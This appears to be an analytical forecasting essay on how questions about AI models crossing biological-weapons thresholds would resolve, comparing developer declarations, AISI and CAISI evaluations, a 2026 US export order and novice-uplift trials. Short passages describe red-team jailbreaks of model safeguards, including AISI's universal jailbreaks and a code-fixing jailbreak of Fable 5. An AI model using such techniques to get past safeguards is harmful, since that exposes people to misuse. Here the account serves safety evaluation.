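xAI also tests its models' abilities. Its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (April 2026) includes a separate assessment of "dual-use capabilities" that covers CBRN, under a newer Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework. But a high score on a biology test amounts to crossing a threshold only if the framework or the question specifies which score counts.

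Meta based its threshold on judgement. Its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 started from catastrophic outcomes, such as the spread of biological weapons to people with little skill, and described scenarios that could lead to them. A model was "critical" if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out such a scenario, and "high" if it would help significantly but not be enough. Meta's "high" differs from OpenAI's High, and readers could confuse the two in a question that resolves on "a High rating from any developer".

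Because of the word "uniquely", Meta could also argue that its model does not qualify if another company has already released one that enables the same attack. Two equally capable models could then get different ratings because one came out first. Google's framework also allows comparison with other models, but at a later step, when Google decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Google may then consider whether other public models are equally capable and have weaker safeguards, but it can still say that its own model has reached the CCL.

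Meta's April 2025 model card for Llama 4 describes tests of whether the model could help people carry out attacks with biological weapons, but does not say which level of Meta's framework the model reached. Llama 4 is also a poor guide to later models such as Muse Wonder.

### A finding that a model did not reach High

In August 2025, less than three weeks after rating ChatGPT agent as High, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models that anyone can download and modify. OpenAI's staff had adapted the larger model to test how capable a determined user might make it, and OpenAI concluded that even the adapted version did not reach High in biology.

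This determination matters more than it would for a model that OpenAI runs on its own servers, where the company can monitor users, block answers and withdraw the model. OpenAI loses that control once people have downloaded the weights, so it had to consider what the model could do after others modified it, as well as what it could do at release.

The finding is evidence for resolving No on a question about whether OpenAI would release an open-weight model rated High, but it covers only the methods OpenAI tried. Someone may later find a better way to improve the model, and a question that resolved No in 2025 would not reopen.

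### Chinese developers and the meaning of silence

Several of the best-known open-weight developers are Chinese, and they have published much less about biological risk. In its July 2025 comparison of seven developers, the Future of Life Institute listed "None" for biological and chemical testing of DeepSeek's R1, and more than ten evaluations for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 companies that have published safety policies, including Meta, xAI, South Korea's Naver and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, but not DeepSeek, Moonshot or any other developer from mainland China.

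The table shows whether each of these developers has stated that a model reached the developer's own capability threshold for biological weapons.

| Developer | Form of threshold | Statement | Answer on that statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Judgement about uplift, with a lower alert threshold | Gemini 4 Argon, October 2026: cannot rule out that the model is approaching the CCL | No |
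| xAI | Share of restricted queries answered (August 2025) | Grok 4.20, April 2026: assesses CBRN capability | No, because an answer rate is not a capability level |
| Meta | Judgement about whether a model uniquely enables an attack (February 2025) | Llama 4, April 2025: describes tests but gives no verdict | No |
| OpenAI, for gpt-oss only | Judgement about help to novices | August 2025: did not reach High | No, because OpenAI tested the model and ruled it out |
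| DeepSeek | None on METR's list | R1, July 2025: no biological testing in the Future of Life Institute's comparison | No, by default |

The answer is No in every row, but the evidence for it ranges from a completed assessment to none. A question about "any leading developer" would resolve Yes because of Anthropic's CB-1 finding for Claude Mythos 5.1, even though that finding provides no information about DeepSeek's models. If the question asked about "all leading developers", one company that reported nothing could keep the answer at No indefinitely.

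How much a No should change a forecaster's mind depends on how likely the company was to report a crossing. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has crossed a threshold. The developer would announce 80% of real crossings, and would also make a precautionary announcement for 10% of models that had not crossed. If it announces nothing, the probability that the model has crossed falls to

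0.2 / (0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 18%

If the developer never announces anything, the probability stays at 50%. Both questions resolve No. For the second developer, a forecaster should put the chance of a Yes close to zero even while believing the model may well be dangerous. A forecast of 2% would get a Brier score of 0.0004, which looks excellent but reflects only the forecaster's knowledge that the company doesn't publish.

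Developers with safety policies can also report late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, and Fortune reported on 9 April 2025 that the card was still missing a week after a spokesperson had called it "forthcoming". The spokesperson said that Google had tested the model before releasing it. A question that relied on the card and closed on 9 April would have resolved No, whatever the tests had found. OpenAI had also published its system card for Deep Research weeks after the launch.

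If a report is late, the resolver can wait for it. DeepSeek, however, had made no commitment that would lead anyone to expect a report. Users can also strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, so whether it is dangerous depends mainly on its ability, which the developer has not described. Outsiders can download and test the model, as some governments have done with Chinese models, but their results would not count if the question accepts only the developer's own statement.

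## Findings and acts by governments

Government tests could provide evidence on models whose developers publish nothing about biology, and a second opinion on models whose developers do. But in their main reports from 2025 and 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did not name the models it tested on biology, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did not test whether the models it named could help someone make a biological weapon.

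Governments can also act against a model directly. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users from two of its models. The order would be hard to use in a question about biology because the government gave no specific reason in its letter, though an order seems like a clearer event than an evaluation.

### British results without model names

In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute published its first general analysis of two years of testing. It had studied more than 30 leading systems, and it concentrated in the report on models that companies released between 2022 and October 2025. These were its main results on biology:

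| Test | Human experts | Models |
|---|---|---|
| More than 280 open questions on biology | 38% | Up to 60% higher than the experts, or about 61% |
| Questions about biology experiments that have gone wrong | 44% | Almost 90% higher, or about 83% |
| Similar questions with photographs, in the form a novice might ask them | 42%, 48% and 64% on three tasks | First beat the experts in mid-2025 |
| Writing laboratory protocols, graded out of 10 | Not given | First feasible protocols in late 2024 |
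| Designing plasmids, rings of DNA used in genetic engineering | Not given | Find the right sequences, but struggle to produce a complete design |

The protocol test is the most closely connected to practical work. A score below five means that a protocol lacks something essential. Other AI models grade the protocols, and AISI tested selected ones in a laboratory to check that the grades were realistic. The models' clearest limit was in the plasmid test, where they often failed to join the pieces of DNA in the correct order.

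AISI also compared groups of people, which is closer to how developers define uplift. Non-experts wrote protocols for viral recovery, a procedure for obtaining live virus in the laboratory. Those who used a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with those who had only the internet. The confidence interval was 2.8 to 7.9, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

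The figure is easy to misread because odds are not probabilities. If a share p of a group succeeds, its odds are p/(1 − p). If 5% of the internet group wrote a feasible protocol, multiplying their odds by 4.7 gives a success rate of about 20% with the model, a fourfold uplift. If 50% of the internet group succeeded, the rate with the model would be about 82%, less than a twofold uplift. AISI published the ratio without the two success rates, so a forecaster can't tell which case is closer. A forecaster also can't compare 4.7 with the 2.8-fold and fivefold marks in Anthropic's planning trial for Claude Opus 4, because that trial concerned average scores.

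In other internal studies, AISI found that novices with access to a language model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. This is more direct evidence than any written test, but AISI gave no numbers. The link between heavier use and success is also ambiguous, because the most diligent participants may have both asked more questions and worked more carefully.

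AISI left out the names of models and companies, saying it wanted to show trends rather than compare developers. It measured models against human experts, but nobody has defined outperforming a PhD holder on the test questions as the point at which a model becomes dangerous. The institute wrote that it also assesses systems against developers' own risk thresholds, but it did not include those results, which could settle many of the forecasting questions discussed so far.

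The report could settle a question about AISI's own measurements, such as whether the institute would report that AI at least doubled non-experts' odds of writing a feasible protocol. The question's writer would still have to specify which date counts. AISI dates each result by the model's original release, even when it tested a later version. A question about when AI first wrote a feasible protocol could therefore resolve to late 2024, when the model came out, or to December 2025, when the public learned of the result.

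### Newer British work and the international report

AISI's later *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (26 October 2026) describes ReproBAIT, a narrower test that the institute built with SecureBio. Some developers of specialised biological AI tools withhold part of the method or data, partly to prevent misuse. ReproBAIT measures whether general coding agents can recreate such a tool from the limited public information. If they can, withholding the details gives less protection than the developers hoped. A forecasting question could use a ReproBAIT score, but a forecaster would need several further assumptions to link a rebuilt tool to a weapon.

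Public warnings by officials are even less useful. On 13 October Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, warned that AI could change the biological weapons threat. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reported his warning alongside AISI's finding that models struggled to design plasmids from start to finish. That finding matches the one in the trends report, which covered models released up to October 2025. A resolver could easily mistake the article for a new assessment of the models available in October 2026.

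Independent experts wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026* with the backing of more than 30 countries and international organisations. It says that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. This accurately summarises what Anthropic and OpenAI announced, so it isn't independent evidence. If a question required both a developer's declaration and confirmation from an international body, a resolver might count this passage as the confirmation and so let the same announcement satisfy both conditions.

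### American reports without weapons tests

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards. CAISI's reports are easier for a resolver to use because it names the model and gives scores. On 1 May 2026 it published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, on nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics (CAISI, 2026). CAISI concluded that the model was about eight months behind the leading American models.

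Biology contributed very little to that conclusion. CAISI gave its five domains equal weight, so the natural sciences together made up a fifth of the overall rating. The two science benchmarks, one of graduate-level exam questions and one of olympiad problems, mix biology with physics and chemistry. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% on the first and 74% on the second. Neither benchmark tests whether a model can help someone obtain or spread a pathogen. CAISI tested another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, on a similar range of subjects. It also worked with AISI on *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which focused on cyberattacks.

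CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) tests whether the model refuses sensitive biological questions. CAISI used a private set of questions and measured "compliance and detail, not accuracy", so a model that gave long, confident and wrong instructions would look as risky as one that gave correct instructions. GLM-5.2 answered fewer of the questions than other Chinese models, but many more than the American models in the comparison.

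Users can strip the refusals from an open-weight model, so the information GLM-5.2 can provide without them matters more than what it provides with them. CAISI tested models with their trained refusals in place, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic remove them for their own biology tests. CAISI acknowledged that its safeguards results give only a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

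A resolver should not combine CAISI's rating of GLM-5.2 with Epoch AI's judgement of GPT-5.2 and count the result as a government finding. CAISI rated GLM-5.2 as similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and Epoch AI has suggested that GPT-5.2 could probably help people with basic training create a biological threat. Together, these assessments would imply that anyone can now download a model with that ability. The inference is worth taking seriously as a warning, but it is weak because CAISI's overall rating contains hardly any biology and Epoch AI did not base its judgement on a trial with novices.

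The GLM-5.2 report also shows why a deadline should refer to the date of publication. CAISI put 8 July 2026 on the cover but included the company's market value as of 17 July, so this version cannot have been published on 8 July. If a question closed on 10 July, its resolver would need to find out whether CAISI had released an earlier version by then.

| Publication | Names a model | What it tests in biology | Danger threshold for biology |
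|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, December 2025 | No | Knowledge, protocols, troubleshooting, plasmid design, help to non-experts | None, only comparisons with experts or other people |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General science questions | None |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General science questions; willingness to answer sensitive ones | None |

A question such as "Will CAISI report that a Chinese model answers more sensitive biological queries than American models?" could resolve Yes based on the July report. None of these publications could settle whether a particular model had crossed High, CB-1 or an equivalent level set by a government.

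### The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an export control directive from the US government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government cited national security authorities and told the company to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Export controls mainly restrict what people send abroad, but US rules can also treat sharing technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export.

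Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, American or not, to make sure it complied, but left its other models available. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called the order an escalation in the use of export controls against leading AI models. A question writer in the spring of 2026 might well have asked about a ban, a recall or a licensing rule and left out export controls, which the government actually used.

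The government gave no details of its security concern in the letter. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. It had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique uncovered a few minor, already known software vulnerabilities. Anthropic said the jailbreak "essentially" consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same.

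Every specific detail in this account concerns cybersecurity. Anthropic mentioned in passing that its safeguards also cover other kinds of misuse, but it did not mention biology. However, Anthropic wanted the government to withdraw the order, and the government may have had concerns that it did not share with the company. The public evidence that cybersecurity motivated the order is fairly strong, and there is almost none that biological risk did.

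The government later eased the restrictions, and by November Anthropic was selling a successor model, Claude Fable 5.2.

### Why the order would not settle a question about biology

To resolve a hypothetical question on whether any government would "restrict an AI model over biological risk" by the end of 2026, the resolver would first have to decide what the government had restricted. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the directive did not require a general shutdown. The government barred foreign nationals from using the models, and Anthropic chose to extend the suspension to everyone else. The directive probably counts as restricting a model, but a question about whether a government would "order a model's withdrawal" should resolve No.

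A greater difficulty is that nobody has shown a biological motive for the order. A resolver could therefore choose No, or leave the question open in case the government publishes one. It would be too loose to choose Yes on the grounds that "national security" includes biological weapons and that a jailbreak that works for code might work for pathogens. By that reasoning, almost any national security order against a general-purpose model would count as a biological one.

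The need for a public reason also lowers the right forecast. For illustration, suppose there is a 30% chance that a government restricts a model in a given year, a 25% chance that biology is among its reasons if it does, and a 40% chance that it publicly says so if biology is a reason. The probability of a Yes is

0.30 × 0.25 × 0.40 = 3%

The probability of a restriction that is actually about biology is 0.30 × 0.25 = 7.5%. Under these assumptions, the question would miss three in five of the cases it was written to detect.

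The resolver would also have had to rely on Anthropic's statement, because much of what the public knows about the contents of the June letter comes from it. Choosing a government act would therefore not have let the question writer avoid depending on a company's announcement.

Even a clear order would be uncertain evidence about what a model can do. If Anthropic was right that rival models could find the same vulnerabilities, the government restricted Fable 5 for an ability that was already widely available. Anthropic also argued that applying the same standard across the industry would stop essentially all new releases. The order may reflect a real danger that officials kept secret, or one administration's reaction to one report. The easing of the restrictions doesn't show which explanation is right, because the government may have changed its mind about the danger or Anthropic may have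 improved its safeguards.

### Voluntary access and unpublished results

Statutes now place some duties on developers, but both agencies examine unreleased models mainly by agreement with the companies. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the official page for CAISI under its new name, lists "voluntary agreements" with developers among the centre's tasks, and biosecurity and chemical weapons among the risks it will evaluate. The name change is a small problem for open questions that cite CAISI, though most resolvers would presumably accept CAISSI as its successor.

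An agency needs the company to give it access to test a model whose weights are not public, and a British agency may also need the American government's goodwill. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* cites reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. In a letter published in September 2026, AISI said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to Claude Mythos 5.1.

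This affected Mythos 5.1, the model for which Anthropic made its plain CB-1 finding. A forecaster who wanted AISI to confirm that finding would have had to wait. AISI did test the next version, Mythos 5.2, before its release in November. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said AISI was also evaluating Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but added that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". If a question runs for several years and depends on British testing, its answer will depend partly on relations between Britain and the United States.

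A government body with access to a model may not publish what it finds. AISI's chemistry and biology team shares its findings directly with leading AI companies, British officials and allied governments. It withholds the details of high-risk tests to prevent misuse, which is sensible because a detailed account of where a model succeeds could help an attacker. But the institute could publish a verdict without those details, and in the trends report it also withheld the models' names.

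In the United States, some of the relevant work may be classified. NIST assigns its renamed centre, CAISI, "unclassified evaluations" and expects it to work with the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies. CAISI has also overseen TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a testing group that draws on several federal departments. When the administration announced plans to test upcoming models, it did not disclose the terms of its agreements with the companies or what controls it might impose after a bad result. If officials concluded in a classified report that a model gives dangerous help with pathogens, a public question about a "government finding" would still resolve No at its deadline.

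An agency that depends on voluntary access to companies' models also has a reason to hesitate before naming a model that scored badly, because the company could withdraw that access. There is no direct evidence that this pressure has changed a published result.

The American centre has a more explicit conflict of interest. Besides testing models, it is supposed to oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and to help ensure US dominance of international standards. A finding that an American model had crossed a biological weapons threshold would help foreign governments argue for such regulation. The centre would not face this conflict in making a similar finding about a Chinese model.

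The June order adds a problem specific to Anthropic. The company says it worked with the US government, AISI and others to attack Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. The US government then suspended access to the model in the same month that this work became public. If the American centre later published a harsh assessment of an Anthropic model, critics could see it as an attempt to justify the order, and they could see a mild one as part of a settlement. Either assessment might be sound, but outsiders would need to see the tests to know.

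Britain has closer commercial ties with the companies. In the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), the government announced a new organisation with up to £300 million in public funding and company commitments. According to the St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, which reprints the announcement, £100 million comes from the government, £100 million from OpenAI and up to £100 million from Anthropic. The companies will contribute mostly computing credits, technical support and access to models. The lab will be an independent non-profit and will start with detecting outbreaks and developing vaccines and treatments, so it is unlikely to rule on whether a model is dangerous. But it gives the government another reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models AISI tests.

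### The case for the agencies' independence

Despite these pressures, the agencies have a better claim to independence than the developers. They do not sell the models, so a worrying result does not delay a product of theirs or create work for their engineers. AISI has also published results that reflect badly on the companies that give it access. It reported finding a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, and that the answers it extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

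AISI also reported improvement. For two leading models released six months apart, it measured how long an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak for requests about biological misuse. The expert needed 10 minutes for the first model and more than seven hours for the second, about 40 times as long. AISI reported this improvement along with the finding that both models failed, which suggests that it was not just trying to please the companies and probably was not trying to alarm the public.

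An outside evaluation can reach a different result from the developer's own, as CAISI's did for DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's results put the model about level with American models released two months earlier, while CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, which makes it harder to attribute the difference to an American agency marking down a Chinese rival. It also ran the model on its own servers and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it had set the model up properly. Two months later, CAISI described GLM-5.2, also Chinese, as probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and potentially harder to jailbreak than the other Chinese models it had evaluated.

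The agencies also benefit from their links with the security services. To judge whether a model helps an attacker, evaluators need some knowledge of what real attackers know and where they fail, and officials can draw on intelligence that a company's staff may never see. These links make the results harder to publish, but they could make a published finding more informative than one based on written tests alone.

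A government finding would be most valuable if it contradicted a developer, for example if AISI stated that a named model had crossed a threshold its developer said it had not. The institute already tests systems against companies' thresholds, so it could publish such a finding without revealing dangerous details. Until an agency does so for biology, a question that relies on a government finding is likely to resolve No by default, even if officials have privately concluded otherwise.

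## What a declaration says about a model's real capability

No government agency has said publicly whether a named model crossed a developer's threshold in biology, so forecasters have had to rely mostly on developers' own declarations. A declaration should change their minds less if the developer would often have made it about a harmless model, which is probably true of the precautionary declarations of 2025. A large laboratory trial that summer found no clear benefit to novices from the models of the time, though it was too small to rule out a moderate one.

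### The main cases compared

| Case | Trigger | Who judged | Strength of the claim | Outside checks | Related questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Anthropic could not rule out CBRN-3 | Anthropic | Precautionary activation | Deloitte's specialists and other outsiders tested the model | Yes on Mowshowitz's market; "Other" on a market about dates; the market that required an unhedged assertion was open in its latest copy |
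| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Small gains over models already close to High | OpenAI | Precautionary rating | SecureBio and Signature Science tested the model | Yes in the AI Digest survey; unresolved on Metaculus a year later |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | The model reached Google's alert threshold | Google | Early warning, with more study needed | Experts graded its answers, but Google kept its threat models secret | None known |
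| gpt-oss, August 2025 | OpenAI tested a version adapted for misuse | OpenAI | Determination that it did not reach High | Anyone can download and test the model | None known |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, 2026 | Assessment for the system card | Anthropic | Determination that it "has CB-1 capabilities" | AISI reported in September that it had no access | Does not settle the questions on CBRN-4 and ASL-4 |
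| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Export control order | US government | Restriction with no stated biological reason | Anthropic is the main source on the order's contents | Would not settle a question about biology |

Anthropic's statement about Mythos 5.1 is the only one in the table that says a model has crossed a biology threshold.

Models of similar ability can also receive different declarations. Ho and Berg considered OpenAI's o4-mini broadly as capable as Claude Opus 4. OpenAI rated o4-mini below High in April 2025, and Anthropic activated ASL-3 protections for Opus 4 in May. The two models may have differed in biological capability, but as Ho and Berg noted, it was unclear how o4-mini would have done in Anthropic's planning trial. A forecaster who looked only at the declarations would have judged Opus 4 much more dangerous, although the companies may only have differed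 in caution.

### How far to move a belief

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

P(helps | declaration) = P(declaration | helps) × P(helps) / P(declaration)

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model truly helps novices, meaning that it would make them substantially more successful in a real laboratory. The developer activates safeguards 90% of the time if the model does help and 50% of the time if it doesn't. The chance of an activation is then

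0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 58%

and the chance that the model helps, once the developer has activated safeguards, is 0.18 / 0.58, or about 31%.

A strict determination is rarer and more informative. If the developer makes one 60% of the time when the model helps and 5% of the time when it doesn't, the same steps give these results:

| | Precautionary activation | Strict determination |
|---|---|---|
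| Chance of the declaration if the model helps | 90% | 60% |
| Chance of the declaration if it does not | 50% | 5% |
| Overall chance of the declaration | 58% | 16% |
| Belief that the model helps, after the declaration | 31% | 75% |
| Belief that the model helps, if there is no declaration | 5% | 10% |

These inputs are all invented, but they show why a forecast of an announcement is a poor substitute for a forecast of danger. Someone who read a market at 58% as the chance of a dangerous model would overestimate that chance almost threefold. A market can also understate the danger. If a developer hedges so much that it makes a determination for only 20% of models that help and 1% of those that don't, the market should be at about 5%, although the chance that the model helps is still 20%.

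When a developer is cautious, the absence of an activation is more informative than an activation. In the example, an activation raises the forecaster's belief from 20% to 31%, while its absence lowers it to 5%. By this reasoning, Anthropic's decision to keep Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2 was stronger evidence that Sonnet 4 was safe than the activation for Opus 4 was evidence that Opus 4 was dangerous.

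The result depends most on how often the developer raises a false alarm. Anthropic had largely decided to protect its next flagship model before it had the test results, so a false-alarm rate of 50% is probably too low for Opus 4. If the chances of an activation were 95% for a model that helps and 90% for one that doesn't, an activation would raise the probability that the model helps only from 20% to 21%. False alarms also weaken determinations. If a developer wrongly makes one for 20% of harmless models instead of 5%, a determination raises the probability from 20% to 43%, not 75%. Nobody has measured these rates, because that would require checking a series of declarations against laboratory results.

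A forecaster also has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. Anthropic published Opus 4's test scores with its announcement, so a forecaster who has already adjusted for those scores should adjust for the activation only to the extent that it reflects unpublished evidence. OpenAI's rating of ChatGPT agent eight weeks later concerned another model and relied heavily on the same kinds of evidence, written tests and expert opinion, so it was not an independent confirmation.

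### The laboratory trial of 2025

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, directly tested whether AI helps novices with laboratory work, which the declarations could only suggest. They recruited 153 people around Boston with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory methods. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet with leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

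The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions between 26 June and 22 August 2025. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that also contained irrelevant ones. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Together, these tasks resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

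Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance. The group with AI did better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, and they succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, more people reached the step with AI than without it.

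Since so few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in the trial, which included two simpler ones, after they had seen the data. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may therefore have made novices somewhat worse, or more than doubled their chances. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, describes a positive trend that is not statistically significant in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

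The trial was much less sensitive than its designers had planned. They had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

If AI truly doubled the odds, the trial would still miss the effect 64% of the time. If AI had no effect, the trial would find no significant difference at least 95% of the time. The lack of a significant difference should therefore lower the forecaster's belief in the example from 20% to about 14%, or to about 7% if "truly helps" means tripling the odds. A forecaster who had gone up to 31% after an activation should come back down to about 23% or 11%, respectively. These estimates are rough because they use only the fact that the difference was not significant.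 The trial is a slightly weaker reason to lower the estimate than a precautionary activation is to raise it if "truly helps" means doubling the odds, but a stronger one if it means tripling them.

### What the trial means for the 2025 declarations

The participants could use Claude Opus 4 with its safety classifiers switched off, so the trial bears fairly directly on Anthropic's activation. The interval reaches 2.62, which is consistent with Anthropic's statement that it could not rule out significant help to people with basic training. The trial does count against reading the activation as a finding that Opus 4 had crossed CBRN-3, but participants could switch freely between models, so nobody can separate the effect of Opus 4 from that of the others.

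The link is weaker for OpenAI because ChatGPT agent is not among the models that Hong and colleagues list. Participants started with o3 and other models that OpenAI had not rated High, and got GPT-5 on 7 August, about two weeks before the trial ended. The result still fits what the experts who tested ChatGPT agent for OpenAI had expected. They thought most of the benefit would go to people with laboratory experience, and the trial excluded anyone with much of it.

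The trial also covered only part of what the thresholds describe. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and nobody had to turn a virus into a weapon. Ho and Berg had warned before the trial that providing the infrastructure in such studies may exaggerate the benefit of AI, while a short study may understate it, because attackers may have more time and motivation.

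Written tests had suggested a much larger effect. OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a METR (2026) post by one of the trial's senior authors. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, allowing up to 13 hours for some. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models came from the same generation as those in the laboratory trial, though only 11% of the participants used Opus 4.

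The two results are compatible, because knowing what to do and doing it are different skills. Developers' evidence in 2025 came almost entirely from written work, so it probably overstated how much their models helped novices in the laboratory. People also have trouble using models well. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models alone often beat the novices using them. In the laboratory, both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, and people who used AI more were not clearly more successful at growing cells.

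### How forecasters reacted

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the laboratory result before it was known. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecast was for 12% of participants to complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. The virologists expected 30% and 40%. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, came closest with 8% and 16%, but they still expected AI to double the success rate.

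Epoch AI concluded from the AI Digest survey that forecasters had underestimated this kind of uplift, and it cites another study of superforecasters and biology experts that found the same. Forecasts of the laboratory results, however, were too high. Different people answered the two surveys, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the lesson of the Bayesian example that forecasters can underestimate the chance of an announcement and still overestimate how much help novices actually get.

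The institute also asked about the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, using nearly the same minimum for deaths or damage as in its survey of biology experts. Among the 65 people who answered again after learning the trial's result, the median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and 30 of them did not change their answer. The researchers then asked them to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without. With that fivefold uplift, the median estimate rose to 0.7%.

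A declaration should move this estimate by much less than such a trial would. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 0.7% if a model helps novices and 0.3% if it doesn't. With a 20% chance that the model helps, the overall risk is 0.38%. A precautionary activation raises that chance to 31% and the overall risk to 0.42%, while a strict determination raises the overall risk to 0.60%. So even a forecaster who takes declarations seriously has little reason to change their estimate because of a precautionary activation alone.

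### Newer evidence

The models in the laboratory trial are now more than a year old, and some of their failures were mistakes that newer models may not make. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the AI group's transcripts and notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They looked at the DNA assembly task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces before doing any laboratory work.

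The original analysis counted 56 people as choosing correctly. Only 12 of them (21%) completed the task, which suggested that most had failed for lack of practical skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that many had ordered both right and wrong pieces, then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used the right pieces and a method that could work, and the success rate among those 29 was 41%.

This is probably the high end, since people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. But the models often gave wrong advice at a step that needs no manual skill, and the reanalysis found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. The trial is therefore weaker evidence about current models, and a poor reason to doubt Anthropic's 2026 finding that Mythos 5.1 has CB-1 capabilities.

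Benchmarks also suggest that the models have improved at relevant tasks. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many test questions no longer distinguish between models, but recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that may matter for real-world risk. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, calls the evidence on laboratory tasks mixed. Besides the trial with novices, it cites work showing that current models can accurately guide a user through recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. This is worrying, but it doesn't show how many novices could follow the guidance.

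Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the laboratory trial with 2026 models. Two newer trials with human participants tested only planning. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty et al., 2026) describes a large Amazon trial in which non-experts planned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Some had access to an AI model from the start, some never had access, and some wrote a plan without the model and used it to revise the plan the next day. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model.

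The instructions sometimes reached an expert standard in all four areas, but Gupta and colleagues confirmed a material improvement in the plans only for radiological weapons. A developer that based its threshold on the quality of a model's instructions could therefore declare a biological danger that a comparison with a control group would not confirm.

The other trial, in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), tested whether the AI developer's new model, Beam, helped novices plan the reconstruction of a virus more than Kimi K3 did. The trial was small and covered a single pathogen, and its result was not statistically significant. Because the comparison group also had an AI model, the trial could show whether releasing Beam adds to the existing danger, but not how much either model helps compared with the internet. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials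 for more capable models.

### The case for taking declarations seriously

Developers know more about their models than outsiders do, because they can test a model before release with its refusals removed and they see results that they never publish. Outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 4 was qualitatively different from earlier models, and a reader of the system card can't judge how convincing those testers were in person. A declaration may therefore be informative even when the published scores look unremarkable.

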